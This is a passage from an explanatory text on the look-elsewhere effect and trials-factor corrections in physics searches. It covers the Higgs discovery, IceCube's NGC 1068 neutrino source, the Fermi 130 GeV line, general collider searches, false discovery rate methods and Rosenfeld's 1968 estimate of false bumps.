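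Two separate experiments had their largest excess at nearly the same mass, and neither global significance included this evidence. If a physicist had taken the 126 GeV from ATLAS as given and searched the CMS data only within a few GeV of it, the trials factor would have been small.

#### What the new data added

The 2012 data provided a cleaner test, because the 2011 data had already shown where to look. In the 2012 data alone, ATLAS found an excess of 4.9σ at 126.5 GeV and CMS one of 3.8σ at about 125 GeV. These are local significances, but they need little correction, because only an excess near the mass suggested by the 2011 data would have counted as confirmation.

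The two collaborations nevertheless based their headline results on the combined data from both years. For ATLAS, the full-range correction reduced the significance by 0.8σ, from 5.9σ to 5.1σ, compared with a reduction of 1.3σ in February, even though the trials factor had grown from 60 to 100. The correction therefore had little effect on how one should read the discovery, though it had greatly changed the reading of the earlier hint.

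The correction lowered the CMS result below 5σ, to 4.5σ or 4.6σ. CMS still called it an observation, because physicists apply the 5σ convention to the local significance. If they had applied it to the global significance, only ATLAS would have qualified in July 2012. Later data removed any doubt, and physicists have since measured the particle's properties in detail.

#### Why published trials factors for the Higgs disagree

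Grosso and colleagues give a trials factor of about 100 for the Higgs boson. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives 20 to 30 and uses 26 in its calculations. Both cite the ATLAS discovery.

Part of the difference arises because the two factors apply to excesses of different significance. The factor of 100 is the ratio of the two p-values that ATLAS published, 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, so it applies to an excess of 5.9σ. The factor of 26 applies to an excess of 3σ. As the Gross–Vitells method predicts, the trials factor grows with the significance of the excess. Extrapolating ATLAS's February factor of 60 at 3.5σ to 5.9σ gives about 95, close to the 100 that ATLAS found in July. At 3σ, the same search would have a factor of just over 50.

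That still leaves a discrepancy of about two, which the mass range can explain. ATLAS's figures give 26 for 114–146 GeV in February and about 34 for 110–150 GeV in July, so a factor of 20 to 30 is reasonable for a narrow range, but *Binary Hypothesis Testing* presents it as the factor for the full range. A factor of 26 at 3σ grows to about 47 at 5.9σ, which would make the global significance 5.2σ instead of the 5.1σ that ATLAS reported. The paper also describes the 4.6σ from CMS as covering the full range, whereas CMS gave it for 115–130 GeV.

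A trials factor therefore means little without the range and the local significance that go with it.

### IceCube and the list of 110 sources

Physicists can also reduce the correction by choosing in advance which places to test. Researchers using the IceCube neutrino telescope have searched the same data with and without such a preselected list.

IceCube searches the sky for sources of high-energy neutrinos. Nearly all the neutrinos it detects are background, produced when cosmic rays hit the Earth's atmosphere, so a source would appear as a small cluster of extra neutrinos from one direction. In *Evidence for neutrino emission from the nearby active galaxy NGC 1068* (2022), the IceCube Collaboration analysed about 670,000 events recorded between 2011 and 2020.

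The first search scanned almost the whole northern sky on a grid of points about 0.2 degrees apart. At each point, the physicists tested for a cluster of neutrinos, and repeated the scan under three assumptions about the source's energy spectrum. The strongest excess had a local p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 5.3σ. The global p-value was 2.2%, or 2.0σ, which corresponds to a trials factor of 440,000. The collaboration concluded that the result was not significant on its own.

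The second search tested only 110 objects, chosen before the analysis. The most significant was NGC 1068, a nearby galaxy whose supermassive black hole is drawing in matter. It lies 0.11 degrees from the strongest point in the sky scan, well within the uncertainty on that point's position, so the two searches had found the same excess.

| Search | Local p-value | Global p-value | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|
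| Northern sky | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ (5.3σ) | 2.2 × 10⁻² (2.0σ) | 440,000 |
| List of 110 objects | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ (5.2σ) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (4.2σ) | 110 |

The local significance was slightly lower at the galaxy's position than at the most significant point in the scan, but the galaxy's global p-value was 2,000 times smaller.

Both global p-values are correct because they cover different sets of places. A random cluster could easily appear somewhere in the sky but would be unlikely to coincide with an object on a short list.

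#### How IceCube chose the list

The second p-value is valid only if the neutrino data did not influence the list. The collaboration ranked known gamma-ray sources by their brightness, weighted by IceCube's sensitivity to each part of the sky. It chose this procedure in 2018, when there was no noticeable sign of neutrinos from NGC 1068, and kept it for the 2022 analysis to avoid confirmation bias.

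The collaboration also chose the length of the list so that a 5σ local excess would remain above 4σ after the correction. The p-value at 4σ is about 110 times the p-value at 5σ, so the list could have at most 110 sources. Adding more possible sources would have raised the evidence needed for each one.

The collaboration also tested whether the list as a whole contained more moderately significant sources than expected. It found an excess from NGC 1068 and two other galaxies, with a global significance of 3.4σ. Strictly, a reader who picks the best of the three searches should correct for that choice too. Multiplying the p-value for NGC 1068 by three gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is still about 4.0σ.

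After the analysis, the physicists checked for known objects near the strongest points in the sky scans and found another galaxy, NGC 4151, only 0.18 degrees from one of those points. NGC 4151 was not on a list of galaxies they had planned to test, so they did not know how many others they would have found equally interesting. They reported the coincidence but said that they could not calculate a global p-value for it.

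#### Was the 2022 result a confirmation?

NGC 1068 had been the strongest source in an earlier search. Aartsen, Ackermann and colleagues (2019), in *Time-integrated Neutrino Source Searches with 10 years of IceCube Data*, found a 2.9σ excess there after correcting for the number of sources. The excess also coincided with the strongest point in their scan of the northern sky.

The 2.9σ and 4.2σ results are not independent, although the increase resembles the growth that a real source would produce. Of the 79 events that contributed most to the 2022 excess, 63 came from the period that the earlier search covered, and all 63 had contributed to that search too. Much of the improvement came from better calibration and more accurate reconstruction of the neutrinos' directions, which the collaboration applied to the whole dataset before looking at the result.

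This is still useful evidence, since better measurements could have moved the cluster away from the galaxy. Instead, the distance between NGC 1068 and the strongest point in the sky fell from 0.35 to 0.11 degrees. But it is weaker evidence than the same increase in entirely new data, which the Higgs searches had in 2012.

### The gamma-ray line at 130 GeV

A result can remain significant after the correction and still be wrong. If dark matter particles annihilate into pairs of photons, the photons should all have nearly the same energy and appear as a narrow line in the gamma-ray spectrum. Few known astrophysical processes could produce a similar line.

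In *A Tentative Gamma-Ray Line from Dark Matter Annihilation at the Fermi Large Area Telescope* (2012), Christoph Weniger searched for a gamma-ray line between 20 and 300 GeV, using 43 months of public data from the Fermi space telescope. He found an excess at 130 GeV in regions near the centre of the galaxy, with a local significance of 4.6σ. The look-elsewhere correction reduced this to 3.2σ, a p-value of about 1 in 1,500. That was much stronger than either Higgs hint had been after correction, but the excess rested on only about 50 photons.

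The Fermi-LAT Collaboration, which operates the telescope's main instrument, then did its own search. *Search for Gamma-ray Spectral Lines with the Fermi Large Area Telescope and Dark Matter Implications* (2013) covered energies from 5 to 300 GeV in five regions of the sky. Its most significant line was at 133 GeV, with a local significance of 3.3σ and a global significance of 1.6σ. By 2015, with 5.8 years of data and a new reconstruction of every event, the local significance at that energy had fallen below 1σ.

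#### Chance or the instrument?

A global p-value of 1 in 1,500 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but an error in the instrument or the analysis could also have produced the line.

One of the Fermi-LAT Collaboration's checks on the galactic centre excess was to look at gamma rays from the edge of the Earth's atmosphere, where cosmic rays produce a smooth spectrum and there should be no dark matter signal. A feature appeared there too, near the same energy, which suggested an instrumental effect, although the feature was too small to account for the whole excess.

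The collaboration also reprocessed the data with an updated energy calibration and used a more detailed model of how accurately the instrument measures each photon's energy. Both changes reduced the significance. The line was also narrower than the instrument's energy resolution, with a significance of 2 to 3σ. The instrument should blur even a perfectly sharp line, so a real signal would probably have looked wider, while a random cluster of photons can be any width.

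More data can help separate these explanations. A real line and a constant instrumental effect both keep adding events, so their significance grows with the square root of the observing time. A fluctuation adds no further excess on average, so its significance falls as background accumulates. Between the 2013 and 2015 analyses, the observing time rose from 3.7 to 5.8 years. A real 3.3σ line should have grown to about 4.1σ, while a fluctuation should have faded to about 2.6σ. The actual drop was larger than fading alone would normally cause, which suggests that the new event reconstruction also contributed or that the later data fluctuated downwards.

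The most plausible explanation is therefore a mixture of a large fluctuation and a smaller instrumental effect.

### The diphoton excess near 95 GeV

CMS has also searched for an additional, lighter Higgs boson that decays to two photons. In 2018, it reported a search from 70 to 110 GeV that found an excess at 95.3 GeV, with a local significance of 2.8σ and a global significance of 1.3σ. In *Search for a standard model-like Higgs boson in the mass range between 70 and 110 GeV in the diphoton final state* (2024), CMS repeated the search with its full 2016–2018 dataset. The largest excess was at 95.4 GeV, at 2.9σ locally and 1.3σ globally.

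A global significance of 1.3σ means that about one background-only search in ten would contain an excess at least this strong. By that measure alone, the result is unremarkable, and CMS reported no significant excess. Theorists have still given it a good deal of attention, partly because other searches found weaker excesses at similar masses.

The most direct check comes from ATLAS, whose *Search for diphoton resonances in the 66 to 110 GeV mass range* (2024) also found no significant excess, only a small one of 1.7σ at 95.4 GeV. Because CMS had already singled out that mass, the ATLAS figure needs almost no look-elsewhere correction. Its p-value of about 4% mildly supports the CMS excess.

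Biekötter, Heinemeyer and Weiglein (2023), in *The 95.4 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS and CMS*, combined preliminary versions of the two results and obtained a local significance of 3.1σ. The combination includes the CMS data that suggested the mass, so it is not a 3.1σ test of a mass chosen in advance.

The history of the CMS excess is less encouraging. The later analysis had more than twice as much data as the earlier one, and a particle produced at the rate implied by the 2018 excess should have reached a local significance of about 4σ, but the significance barely changed. A particle is still possible, because the largest excess in a scan is usually partly due to chance, so the true rate could be lower than the first estimate. An excess near 750 GeV, which both experiments saw in their 2015 diphoton data, disappeared when they added the 2016 data.

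As of the 2024 analyses, the 95 GeV excess had a local significance of about 3σ and a global significance below 2σ, much like the CMS Higgs hint in February 2012. Data from the collider run that began in 2022 can test 95.4 GeV as a mass fixed in advance, with a trials factor close to one.

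## How do physicists correct for searching hundreds of channels at once?

A new particle may decay in several ways. Physicists usually search each final state, or channel, separately because each has its own background. Every extra channel adds more chances for a background fluctuation to look like a signal, beyond those from searching many masses within one channel. Whether this calls for a further correction depends on what the theory predicts.

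### When several channels count as one search

The Standard Model predicts how often a Higgs boson of a given mass decays into each final state. Physicists searching for it can therefore fit all the channels together, with a single parameter for the strength of the signal. Grosso and colleagues explain that this is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of channels, although it still needs one for the scan over masses.

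For many hypothetical particles, theory does not fix the relative rates in different channels. Physicists can then test each channel separately and correct for the number of channels, or fit them jointly with a separate signal strength for each. The joint fit is a single test, but its extra parameters can also fit background fluctuations, so the same improvement in fit is less significant. Suppose physicists fit six independent channels at a known mass, and adding a signal improves the fit by $q = 25$. This is a 5σ result if the channels share one signal strength, but only about 4.0σ if each has its own non-negative strength.

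### What the general searches found

In a general search, physicists sort the recorded collisions by what each collision produced and compare each group with the Standard Model's prediction, rather than starting from a particular hypothetical particle.

In *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF*, Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) searched more than four million events from CDF, one of the two large detectors at the Tevatron, a proton–antiproton collider near Chicago. They divided the events into 399 final states, such as "one photon and one tau" or "four jets" (a jet is a spray of particles from a quark or gluon). They then made four kinds of comparison, each with its own correction for the number of places examined.

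| Comparison | Places examined | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 399 final states | Largest discrepancy 2.7σ |
| Shapes of distributions | 19,650 distributions | 555 discrepancies above 3σ |
| Narrow bumps | 5,036 mass distributions | One bump above 3σ, at 4.1σ |
| Excesses at high total transverse momentum | Final states, with some merged | Smallest p-value 0.08 |

Correcting for the number of final states searched accounted for the discrepancies in the event counts. The largest was a shortage of events containing an electron, a bottom-quark jet and missing momentum, with 690 observed and about 818 expected. Its significance fell from 4.3σ to 2.7σ after correcting for all 399 final states.

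Chance could not account for the discrepancies in the shapes of the distributions. To reach 3σ after correcting for 19,650 distributions, a discrepancy has to be about 5.3σ on its own. Chance would rarely produce even one that large, and CDF found 555. The collaboration thought that 81% of them most likely came from its simulation of low-energy jet production, and attributed the rest to other weaknesses in its model. It also attributed the 4.1σ bump in the combined mass of four jets to the jet simulation. Chance would produce such a bump in only about one search in 50,000, but that figure is valid only if the simulated background is right.

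CDF had already adjusted its simulation to the data using 43 correction factors. It kept this model simple to avoid over-tuning. A more elaborate model would probably have removed more of the discrepancies, but it could also have hidden a real signal.

*General Searches for New Physics* (2008), which describes the same bump search, argues that the flaws in the simulation do not invalidate the method, because they make a bump more likely to pass the threshold for further study. That defence is reasonable for a tool meant to find leads, but a simulation that predicts too many events at some mass could also hide a real bump there.

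In the search for excesses at high transverse momentum, the four most discrepant final states all contained an electron and a muon of the same charge, which is a rare combination. The physicists noticed this pattern only afterwards, so they could not easily estimate its significance. Their procedure, fixed in advance, considered only the single most discrepant final state. Background alone would produce one at least as discrepant in 8% of searches, and the physicists did not pursue the pattern.

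DØ, the Tevatron's other large detector, also recorded excesses. According to *Model Independent Searches for New Physics at the Fermilab Tevatron Collider* (2009), many of the events at high transverse momentum contained a very energetic muon and a lot of missing momentum. Overestimating the muon's momentum would produce this pattern, because the momenta in the event would no longer balance.

*A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018) describes a similar search by ATLAS at the Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS sorted its events into 704 classes, kept 686 for the statistical analysis, and scanned two distributions in each. The CMS version, MUSiC, also covers hundreds of final states. Neither search has found a new particle.

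### Correcting within each distribution, then across all of them

Equally strong excesses in two distributions are not always equally surprising, because a distribution with finer mass resolution has a larger trials factor. Simply choosing the smallest local p-value would favour such distributions. MUSiC therefore corrects at two levels, which Grosso and colleagues describe. In outline:

1. Find the most significant deviation in each distribution.
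2. Simulate about 100,000 background-only versions of that distribution and search each one in the same way. The fraction with a deviation at least as significant is the distribution's corrected p-value, $\tilde{p}$.
3. Find the smallest $\tilde{p}$ among all the distributions.
4. Simulate the whole search many times with background only, and record the smallest $\tilde{p}$ each time.
5. Calculate how often that value is at least as small as the one in the real data. This fraction is the global p-value.

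The correction in step 2 puts all the distributions on the same scale, so background alone has a 1% chance of giving a $\tilde{p}$ of 0.01 or less, whatever the resolution.

If the distributions are independent, the Šidák formula can replace steps 4 and 5. Aaltonen and colleagues say they used this formula for the CDF bumps, assuming no correlations, although Grosso and colleagues write that CDF simulated all its channels together. The four-jet bump was 5.7σ after correcting for the search within its own distribution, and the formula reduced it to 4.1σ. Many of the mass distributions share events, so the formula probably overcorrected. CDF also replaced step 2 with an analytic approximation and ran simulations only for bumps that reached 4.5σ, because simulating every distribution would have taken too much computing.

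The number of simulations limits how small a $\tilde{p}$ physicists can measure. With 100,000 simulations, the limit is around $10^{-5}$. Across 1,000 independent distributions, that corresponds to a global p-value of 1%, or only 2.3σ, so physicists need more simulations of the distribution in question to make a stronger claim.

### BumpHunter and hypertests

Choudalakis, in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*, treats both levels of correction as the same operation. He defines a hypertest as a test that combines other tests, chosen in advance, and uses their smallest p-value as its test statistic. Simulations then show how often background alone would produce a smallest p-value at least that small. Since the result is an ordinary p-value, one hypertest can be a member of another. A search across many distributions is a hypertest whose members are the searches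 within each distribution.

BumpHunter is an algorithm that ATLAS used and that CDF had used in an earlier version. It slides a window along a histogram, moving it by about half its width at a time, and calculates the Poisson probability of finding at least the observed number of events in the window at each position. It repeats this for windows of different widths and keeps the smallest probability. It then does the same with simulated histograms. If the physicist estimated the background by fitting the real histogram, each simulated histogram needs its own fit too. Otherwise the real and simulated results are not comparable.

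A hypertest can include different tests of the same data. For example, a physicist might check one histogram for a bump, a surplus in the total count and a distorted shape. Choudalakis therefore suggests that "look in different ways effect" might be a better name than "look-elsewhere effect".

A larger set of tests can detect more kinds of signal, but it is less sensitive to each one. Choudalakis added three different signals to simulated data and counted how often each produced a p-value of 0.01 or less. BumpHunter reached that level in 21%, 29% and 11% of the datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 37% for a test that was given the signal's location. Scanning may not explain the whole difference, because the second test also used the signal's exact shape, while BumpHunter only counts events in a window.

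### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

A hypertest gives one p-value for the whole search. To find out which channels contain a signal, physicists must make a separate decision for each and choose which kind of error to limit.

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the positives (counted as zero when there are no positives). If a search always produced 20 positives, one of them false, its family-wise error rate would be 100% but its false discovery rate only 5%.

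The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, named after the statisticians who introduced it, limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level $\alpha$. It ranks the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha.$$

The test at that rank and all those above it in the ranking count as positive. Here is an invented example with ten tests and $\alpha = 0.05$:

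| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6–10 | 0.12 or more | 0.030–0.050 | No | No |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 4, so the first four tests are positive, including the one at rank 2 that missed its own threshold. Only the first test would be positive under the Bonferroni correction, and five would be positive with no correction.

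The threshold rises with rank because a false positive matters less among many positives. If all ten tests contained only background, on average 0.19 of them would have a p-value of 0.019 or less. Four tests had p-values that low, so chance would account for roughly 0.19 of the four, or just under 5%.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. For other kinds of correlation, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides each threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for a thousand. This could matter in a general search because the counts in neighbouring classes can be negatively correlated, for example when the detector misses a jet and an event moves from one class to the other.

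Geneticists may test millions of variants for an association with a disease and expect to find many real ones. Grosso and colleagues use this example to explain the appeal of the false discovery rate, because a threshold strict enough to avoid even one false positive would miss most of the real associations. But many such studies still use a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is roughly a Bonferroni correction for a million independent variants.

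A search for a new particle usually tests whether a single signal exists. One false positive would make the whole claim wrong, so physicists limit the family-wise error rate. They accept more mistakes earlier in an analysis, such as when they select jets that seem to contain a bottom quark, because they can measure how common these mistakes are and correct for them later.

### A search in six channels

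Grosso and colleagues compare the procedures in a simulated search for a particle that decays into six channels at unknown rates. They added a signal to three channels, giving two an expected local significance of 4.5σ and one 3.5σ. They then scanned each channel separately and corrected for the mass scan with the Gross–Vitells method. One simulated dataset gave these results:

| Channel | Expected signal | Strongest excess (local) | p-value after mass-scan correction |
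|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5σ | 5.1σ | 0.000015 |
| 2 | None | 1.7σ | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5σ | 2.3σ | 0.39 |
| 4 | None | 1.6σ | 0.92 |
| 5 | None | 2.3σ | 0.29 |
| 6 | 4.5σ | 6.2σ | 0.000000019 |

For a family-wise error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Channels 1 and 6 pass easily and also pass with the other procedures. Channel 3 fails even without a correction for the number of channels. Its signal happened to fluctuate downwards, and after the mass-scan correction it looks less significant than channel 5, which contains only background.

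The correction for six channels is small compared with the one for the mass scan. In channel 1, the mass scan alone has a trials factor of about 100.

One dataset cannot show how often a procedure goes wrong, so the researchers repeated the search 5,000 times. They also ran 3,000 simulations of a small general search with 50 event classes, ten of which contained signals of 2.5σ to 4.5σ.

| Correction across channels or classes | Six channels: runs with a false positive | Six channels: runs that find the weak signal | 50 classes: runs with a false positive | 50 classes: average signals found, out of 10 |
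|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 74% | 85% | 7.0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 9% | 65% | 22% | 4.9 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5% | 52% | 4% | 3.4 |

In the six-channel search, the Bonferroni correction reduced the false positive rate to 2.5% rather than 5% because only three of the channels could produce a false positive. With the correction, the search also missed the weak signal about half the time.

The choice of procedure matters more with 50 classes. Without a correction, about one in five of the selected classes contained only background. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reduced that share to 4% and still found over 40% more of the real signals than Bonferroni did.

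A single particle has the same mass in every channel, but none of these procedures makes the best use of that. In the six-channel dataset, the strongest excess in channel 3 was at a mass of 3.18, close to the 3.04 in channels 1 and 6. A joint fit with one shared mass can use that agreement, and it needs only one mass scan. It also gives the single global p-value that a discovery claim requires, although that p-value must still account for the six free signal strengths.

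### A broad search for leads, then a targeted test

A false positive in a general search does little harm if it only leads to a follow-up study. Grosso and colleagues therefore recommend two stages. Physicists first screen many channels, perhaps with a machine-learning model, and follow up any anomaly with a global significance above 3σ. They then design a search for the specific signal the anomaly suggests and run it on new data. Only this targeted search can support a discovery claim.

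The new data must be independent of the data used for screening, as the 2012 Higgs data were independent of the 2011 data. If physicists test a lead on the same events that produced it, they have to correct for the whole original search.

The correction is much smaller in a follow-up with independent data. In the 50-class example, a signal needs a local significance of about 4.1σ to pass the Bonferroni correction at the 5% level. If the screening produced six leads, each at a definite mass, the follow-up would involve only six tests. A lead would then need about 2.4σ in the new data to pass at the same level, though a discovery claim would require far more.

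In *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena*, a deviation in one dataset defines what ATLAS calls a "data-derived" signal region, which physicists would then examine in a new dataset.

Checking an anomaly in new data guards against chance but not against errors in the simulation, which would appear again. Grosso and colleagues therefore want screening methods to show where in the data an anomaly lies and how much of it known uncertainties could explain. CDF physicists could dismiss their four-jet bump without waiting for new data because they had already seen the same jet problem in hundreds of other distributions.

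## How far does "elsewhere" extend?

Every correction described so far covers a set of places that researchers chose to search, such as a mass range, a list of 110 objects or 399 final states. The same excess would have a different global significance if they had chosen a different set, and no formula determines which set is right.

*Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with playing cards. A random hand of 13 cards contains all four queens with probability 0.0026. But a player who notices the queens would have been just as struck by four kings or four jacks. Counting any four of a kind raises the probability to about 0.034, or one hand in 29. The ace, two, three and four of one suit would also have looked remarkable, and the list of such hands has no obvious end. The probability of a surprising hand is well defined only if the player lists the surprising hands before seeing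 the cards.

### One distribution, several analyses or a whole laboratory

Grosso and colleagues describe three scopes for "elsewhere": a single distribution, a group of related analyses, and everything that an experiment or laboratory does. Each answers a question that a different person might ask. Suppose a graduate student finds a 5σ local excess in a scan with a trials factor of 100. The student's search is one of 50 similar ones in a research programme, and the laboratory runs 1,000. If the searches are independent, the results are:

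| Who is asking | Places counted | Global p-value | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | One mass range | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0σ |
| Coordinator of the programme | 50 searches | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.0σ |
| Director of the laboratory | 1,000 searches | 2.8 × 10⁻² | 1.9σ |

All three p-values are correct. The director should expect chance to produce an excess this strong in about one in 35 such sets of 1,000 searches.

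By convention, physicists report the student's figure, because other people can reproduce it from the published analysis. Nobody formally corrects for all of a laboratory's searches. Physicists usually justify this by saying that each search has its own physical motivation, so it isn't just another random look at the data. That motivation can make some excesses more plausible than others, but it doesn't change how often chance produces one somewhere among the searches.

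Physicists often leave out the middle scope too. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) points to ATLAS papers that examined three, four and nine mass distributions but corrected only for the scan within each one. To estimate the effect of this omission, Chekanov and Weik counted the pairs that can be formed from seven kinds of object: jets, bottom-quark jets, photons, and electrons and muons of either charge. There are 28 pairs, each with its own mass distribution. In background-only simulations, a 5σ local excess in any of the 28 had a global significance of 2.5σ to 2.8σ. With 280 distributions, the global significance fell to about 1.5σ.

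The simulations treated the distributions as independent and gave them all the same shape. Real distributions often share events or fluctuate together, which would make the correction smaller, so Chekanov and Weik offer their figures as a cautious first approximation.

### Should a search count masses already excluded?

Physicists can also disagree about the limits of a single mass range. Experiments at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, had excluded Higgs boson masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. A physicist could argue that the Higgs boson was no longer expected there, so a fluctuation there was not a real opportunity for a false discovery.

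Grosso and colleagues prefer to include the excluded region. A 95% exclusion is much weaker than a 5σ discovery, and most physicists would have wanted to claim a strong signal even below 114.4 GeV. They should therefore count the chance of such a signal appearing by accident. The case is even stronger when an experiment wants to drop masses that it excluded itself the year before, because it would be ignoring its own new data at those masses.

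For the upper limit, they suggest the highest mass at which physicists would still regard a 5σ peak as a plausible signal. A Standard Model Higgs boson becomes rarer at higher masses, and above some mass a search would have no realistic chance of detecting it, so a large peak there would more likely be seen as a mistake than as a Higgs boson.

These choices usually matter less than the number of analyses, and in the ATLAS Higgs search they made little difference.

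### Rosenfeld's count for a whole field

The 5σ convention grew partly out of an attempt to count every place where an entire field was looking. In the 1960s, physicists found new particles as bumps in histograms from bubble chambers, detectors in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Many of the bumps disappeared when somebody repeated the experiment. Rosenfeld (1968) asked in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?* how many false alarms chance alone should produce.

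He started from a survey of bubble-chamber groups in the United States, which had measured about 1.4 million events in a year. He added a guess for other countries and got 2 million. Each event yielded many masses, because physicists could combine its outgoing particles in different pairs, triples and larger groups. This gave about 35 million masses a year, enough for roughly 15,000 histograms with 2,500 entries each, the typical number in a published histogram.

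The number of possible bumps in each histogram was harder to estimate. A histogram with 40 bins has 40 places for a bump one bin wide, 39 for a bump two bins wide, and so on. But most physicists would distrust a one-bin bump or look for other evidence of a particle. Rosenfeld thought each histogram could produce between 10 and 100 deceptive fluctuations, and used 10. That gave 150,000 potential bumps a year, which he stated as "at least 100,000".

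| Local significance | Chance per potential bump | Expected per year, 100,000 bumps | Expected per year, 1.5 million bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 135 | 2,000 |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 48 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 0.4 |

With 100,000 potential bumps, chance would produce a 5σ excess about once in 35 years. At the upper end of Rosenfeld's range, 100 fluctuations per histogram, the interval drops to just over two years (last column). The estimate therefore supports a threshold well above 3σ, but it is too rough to justify 5σ in particular.

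Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ before trying to explain a bump. He thought experimenters who had spent perhaps a year and a million dollars should still publish weaker bumps, but treat anything below about 5σ as a reason to repeat the experiment.

He also made the calculation for the kappa, a particle with a definite mass that several groups had reported and others had failed to confirm. Physicists were making about 400 histograms a year in which it could appear. Fixing the mass left only one bin to check in each histogram, but that still meant about 400 bins a year in which a fluctuation could look like a kappa. Random fluctuations should therefore produce a 3σ kappa signal every year or two, which was roughly the rate of new claims.

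#### The GAME program

Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch wrote a program called GAME that tested bumps without anyone having to estimate how many there could be. When a physicist brought in a histogram with a 4σ peak, his colleagues drew a smooth curve through it, as if the peak were a fluctuation, and the program generated 100 random histograms from that curve. The colleagues then hid the real histogram among the simulated ones and asked people to pick out the most surprising one.

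Grosso and colleagues retell the physicist Luis Alvarez's account of what happened the first time. The experimenter himself picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the other histograms, including his own.

GAME was an early use of pseudo-experiments, with human judgement in place of a test statistic. It automatically allowed for every kind of bump that might catch a physicist's eye within one histogram. But it could not provide strong evidence for a particle, because a real histogram containing only background has a 1 in 101 chance of being the most striking of the set, equivalent to about 2.3σ. It also did not allow for the other histograms the physicist had looked through before bringing in the one with the peak.

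### Choices made after seeing the data

Physicists can also raise the chance of a false alarm by trying different event selections, even at the same mass and in the same kind of plot. Rosenfeld described how someone who saw "something" in a histogram would try to enhance it this way, and warned that with a little enthusiasm they could turn a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation into "4σ" or "5σ".

Suppose a physicist makes five choices about an analysis, such as whether to use wider bins or require a more energetic photon. If each choice has two reasonable options, the analysis has 32 versions. If the physicist tries them all and reports a 3σ result from the best one, the Bonferroni upper limit on the p-value is 32 × 0.00135, or 4.3%, which is only 1.7σ. The true p-value is probably smaller because the versions share most of their events.

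In practice nobody can do even this calculation, because the physicist rarely tries all 32. More typically, the physicist tries one change, sees the bump grow and keeps it. If the bump had shrunk, the physicist would have tried something else, and there is no record of what. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) makes a similar point about pseudo-experiments, which can account for the bins in a histogram but not for all the plots that physicists make while looking for something.

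The usual safeguard is a blind analysis. Physicists choose the event selection, binning, background model and search range before they look at the data where a signal could appear, so they can't tune these choices to enhance a fluctuation. They develop the analysis on simulated events and on real events that should contain no signal, such as those in the sidebands. If a signal could be anywhere in the spectrum, they may look at only a small fraction of the data until the analysis is final.

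A blind analysis still needs a look-elsewhere correction, because the physicist will scan many masses once the data are visible. Blinding also offers little protection if someone finds a mistake after the data are unblinded and has to choose a fix knowing how each option affects the result. Grosso and colleagues leave open whether non-blind analyses should face an additional penalty.

Chekanov and Weik list blinding as one possible reason why ATLAS and CMS have not reported any unexplained local excess of 4.5σ or more. They find this absence odd because they estimate that such an excess in 28 distributions has a global significance of only about 1σ. However, their result for 5σ excesses implies a higher global significance. A 4.5σ fluctuation is about 12 times as likely as a 5σ one, so the chance of seeing one in 28 distributions would be 3–7%, or 1.5σ to 1.9σ. Even with 280 independent distributions,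 the chance would be roughly 25–50%, so the absence of such an excess needs no explanation unless the effective number of distributions is much larger than 280.

### Looking again as the data accumulate

An experiment that runs for years can analyse its data many times, and each analysis is another chance for a fluctuation to cross the threshold. Physicists have called this the "look-elsewhen" effect, or keep-looking bias. It would be most serious if the experimenters stopped as soon as the result looked good enough.

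The effect is small at 5σ. If physicists analyse the data after each of three running periods, the probability that background reaches 5σ at least once is at most three times the probability for a single look. That limit corresponds to 4.8σ. The actual increase is smaller because each analysis includes the data from the earlier ones.

Checking continuously makes surprisingly little difference as well. According to a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, the highest significance that background reaches grows roughly as

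$$\sqrt{2\ln\ln n},$$

where $n$ is the amount of data. This is about 2.3 for a million events and 2.6 for a trillion. It does eventually pass any threshold, but to reach 5 it would need a number of events with more than 100,000 digits. It reaches 2 after only about 1,600 events, so repeated looks are a much greater problem in fields that accept results near 2σ.

Clinical trials face this problem because doctors want to stop a trial early if a treatment is clearly effective or harmful. In a group-sequential design, researchers plan a small number of interim analyses and set a stricter threshold for each to keep the total false positive rate at the intended level. With alpha-spending methods, they decide in advance how much of the permitted error rate they will have used by each stage of the trial, but don't have to fix exactly when they will look.

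Rosenfeld discussed a simple version of the problem in 1968. Most experimenters looked at their data when they had measured about half of it, and the physicist Paul Murphy suggested publishing the two halves as separate experiments. Rosenfeld concluded that splitting the data would not help. He reasoned that a real 4σ effect in the first half should grow to about 5.7σ in the full dataset, and that an effect that didn't was weakening as data were added.

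### E-values and paying for the search in advance

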